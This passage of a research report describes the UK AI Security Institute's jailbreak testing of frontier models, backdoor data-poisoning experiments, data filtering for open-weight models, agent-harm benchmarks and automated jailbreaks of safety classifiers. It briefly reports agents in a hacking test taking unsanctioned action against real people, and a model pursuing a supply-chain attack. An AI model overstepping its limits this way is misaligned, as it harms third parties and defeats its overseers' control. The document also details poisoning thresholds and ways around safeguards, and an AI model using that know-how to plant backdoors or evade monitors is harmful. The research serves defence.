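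Developers have since set up some of the necessary systems. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5. It also planned a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme and is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

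Jailbreaks are often harder to fix permanently than software flaws. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI still expected similar ones. A report is much more useful if the developer uses it to fix the underlying weakness, as Anthropic did when it restructured its safeguards. Private reporting helps less with open-weight models, since fixes don't reach downloaded copies.

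### How much privileged access matters

AISI's testers have access to information that criminals normally don't. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found in 2025 would have been much harder to find without this access and the team's expertise. For GPT-5.6, testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and immediate feedback from the classifiers, whereas an outsider often learns only that an attempt failed.

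This is an advantage for finding and fixing flaws. AISI has a limited number of experts and often only a short time before release, so it makes little sense for them to guess at what the company could tell them. Finding each flaw faster leaves them more time to look for others.

The same access makes the results harder to interpret as estimates of risk, because an outsider without it would probably need longer to do the same. But AISI is one small team working for a limited period, while a released model faces attackers worldwide for as long as it is available. Some of them may learn how the safeguards work, from leaks or their own experiments.

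Privileged access matters mostly for discovering a jailbreak, because once one is found, others can often use it from an ordinary account. A jailbreak that testers found with some protections switched off might not work there, since those protections could block it.

Comparing the times of two equally skilled teams testing the same model, one with privileged access and one with a normal account, would measure the effect directly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported such a comparison in its 2025 write-up.

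### Goodwill or legal powers

All of these tests depended on the companies' goodwill, the weakness that Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out. AISI also has no power to make a company delay a release or fix the problems AISI finds.

The 2026 tests support part of this criticism. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could verify the final safeguards, and Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still attacking it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI had broken its safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. The companies made these decisions alone. The decisions may have been reasonable, since no safeguard is perfect and both companies had other protections in place.

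The published record doesn't show a company punishing AISI for bad news. OpenAI included AISI's pessimistic forecast for GPT-5.6 in its system card and promised further testing. Companies also benefit from the arrangement, because AISI finds flaws they would otherwise have to find themselves or learn about from attackers.

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is the quality of the access. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI and met with its testers about once a week. Anthropic shared a record of its known weaknesses. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but forcing engineers to explain where they think their defences are weakest would be much harder. A company that expected a penalty for each flaw might also share as little as the law allowed.

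The American export controls on Fable 5 were an example of compulsion. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments built on years of voluntary work, so they weren't entirely a result of the controls. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers.

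The law could require a test of the final safeguards before companies release the most capable models, and companies could continue to share more than the law requires. Voluntary cooperation has worked well for finding flaws, but it gives the public little assurance that someone independent has checked the version people use.

OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 to test, but the version was faulty, so a right of access alone wouldn't have solved the problem. AISI would have needed the power to delay the release until it had a working version. That power would make AISI a regulator, and companies might then be less open with its testers.

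## Published experiments on attacks and defences

AISI's researchers also run experiments on models they train themselves or that anyone can download. They publish the design and numerical results of these studies in far more detail than they do for the company tests.

### Can a few bad documents corrupt a model?

AI companies train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can post. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a message contains a certain phrase. In the detective example, a prankster might post pages that teach the publisher's next chatbot to name the murderer whenever someone types a secret phrase.

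Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' usual assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

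The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers also gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

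The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the phrase, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

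The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The smallest model was the least affected at 250 documents, so there was no sign that larger models are better protected. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. An earlier study by other researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, and larger models would require more. One person could easily produce 250 documents. Souly and colleagues suggested that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the documents' smaller share of the training text.

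The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. In one experiment, the backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers raised the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000. An attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests is more dangerous than one that makes it produce gibberish, but the attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a dataset that the company assembles itself, which is presumably harder than posting them on the web.

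Leading commercial models are probably much larger than the study's largest, which had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue at larger sizes. It was also unclear whether so few web documents could teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safeguards, which earlier research had found harder to achieve than gibberish. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the safety training that companies do before releasing a model. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it.

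Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting documents into the training set. That seems right, and it makes the finding somewhat less alarming. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone tampering with Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of a typical training set, so a well-prepared attacker might have met even the old 0.1% requirement. The new result matters most for attackers with fewer resources.

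Developers have one advantage, because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. But spot checks are not enough, because a developer who read one document in every thousand at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called for more work on defences, and these will have to be automated.

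### Can open-weight models be protected?

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from training data, just as they can remove bad documents. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can strip out most other safeguards. Users can undo protective training in minutes with only a few dozen examples, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which the Safeguards team published in August 2025.

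The team rated the available protections and put full-access audits and curating the training data near the top. In a full-access audit, testers can modify the model itself to find out how much harm it could do in the worst case. The ratings were the researchers' best guesses.

Their evidence for curating data came from a study with Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

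The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, which made it hard to measure what the models didn't know. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

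The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not give them the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

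Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one, a limitation that matters for any model with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering also seems much less useful against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harm, since neither requires precise knowledge.

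O'Brien and colleagues admitted that 10,000 steps isn't many. They hoped the real obstacle would be getting good training material, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

In October 2026, a study by AISI's chemical and biological team gave reason to doubt that. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that anyone with suitable data could undo the 2025 safeguard for less than $100 of computing. They then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use these models widely, and developers usually release them with open weights.

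The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them, and the effect grew with model size. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins between the smallest and largest sizes, but 99% as much on other proteins.

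But when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, they recovered nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 even for the largest model, and most of the data is already public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) described the safeguard as "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning." Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from a separate group, similarly reports that harmful knowledge can persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

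In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used only one model family. They measured how well the models make predictions about viral proteins, which isn't the same as the ability to cause harm. Recovery also took more resources as model size increased, which could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

The safety case that Davies co-wrote considers novice attackers with up to $30,000. They could afford to fine-tune a model, but might lack the skill or the data. Filtering therefore probably protects best when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues suggested controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. They saw some promise in restricting data, because their models didn't readily generalise from the viral families in the training data to those left out.

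The results also strengthen the case for full-access audits, because a developer that tests only the filtered model learns little about how it will behave after someone spends $80 modifying it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2025 paper by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including AISI's Kirk and Irving, lists 16 open technical challenges.

### Do agents carry out harmful tasks?

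AgentHarm, which AISI researchers helped to build in 2024, tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. According to the abstract on OATML's site, it has 110 openly malicious tasks (440 with variations) in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment.

The scoring measures competence as well as refusals, because a jailbreak can leave a model confused. An agent may agree to commit a fraud and then fail to carry it out. It gets a high score, which is the bad result, only if it accepts the task and can still complete its several steps.

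The leading models of 2024 were "surprisingly compliant" even without a jailbreak. That finding is now mostly of historical interest because those models are out of date. The tasks are also public, so a newer model might refuse them because they were in its training data.

In AgentHarm the user is the criminal, but later studies also examined attacks in which the user is the victim. Many attacks in the Gray Swan competitions came from third parties, and the second competition also required contestants to hide the attack from the user, who often sees only the agent's final answer. Another benchmark, which Davies and Souly co-wrote, used 194,331 crowdsourced attacks to compare how 34 language models affect the security of the agents built on them.

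AgentHarm doesn't cover agents that do harm without being asked. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Because nobody had made a malicious request, training a model to refuse such requests wouldn't necessarily prevent this behaviour.

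### Is it enough to judge each request alone?

Most safeguard classifiers assess one conversation at a time. In February 2026 the team reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers.

The team doubted that better classifiers would be enough to stop such attacks. When a developer blocks one jailbreak, an attacker with an automated method can generate another. The team recommended that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which it called batch-level monitoring.

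The detective publisher example shows why this helps. A classifier that judges each message separately may block 9,999 of a reader's 10,000 slightly different questions about the murderer and still fail, because one gets through. Anyone who looked at all the messages together would have noticed the reader long before that. The team's attack took more than 600,000 queries against each company's system, so there were many messages in which to spot a pattern.

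Account bans are a simple form of this monitoring, but the team's test left them out by using accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The team said repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. If a developer banned each account after 50 flagged messages, an attack that drew 500,000 flags would require 10,000 accounts. A developer that compared those accounts might notice that they were all sending similar messages.

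Monitoring across interactions also has drawbacks. It raises privacy concerns because the developer has to keep and compare records of what people send, and security researchers with good reasons for odd requests may look like attackers.

The fine-tuning services that Davies worried about in February 2025 have the same weakness. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a paper he wrote that year with Winsor, Souly and others, concluded that checking training examples or requests one by one can't reliably prevent misuse.

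An experiment by McKenzie, Davies and others suggests that blocking known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will block new ones. They built layered safeguards and tested the classifier against three known attacks, none of which succeeded on a set of requests related to catastrophic harm. An attack designed specifically for layered defences then succeeded 71% of the time, according to the abstract on OATML's site.

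The team told Anthropic and OpenAI about its February 2026 results before publishing them, and both companies developed countermeasures. The team withheld some details of the method and released no code or working jailbreaks. This seems a reasonable compromise, because other developers learned that they should watch for patterns while the attack remained hard to copy. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

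The five days that Trajectory Labs spent on the same attack against Claude Fable 5 may therefore have been too few, though Anthropic's defences may also have improved by then.
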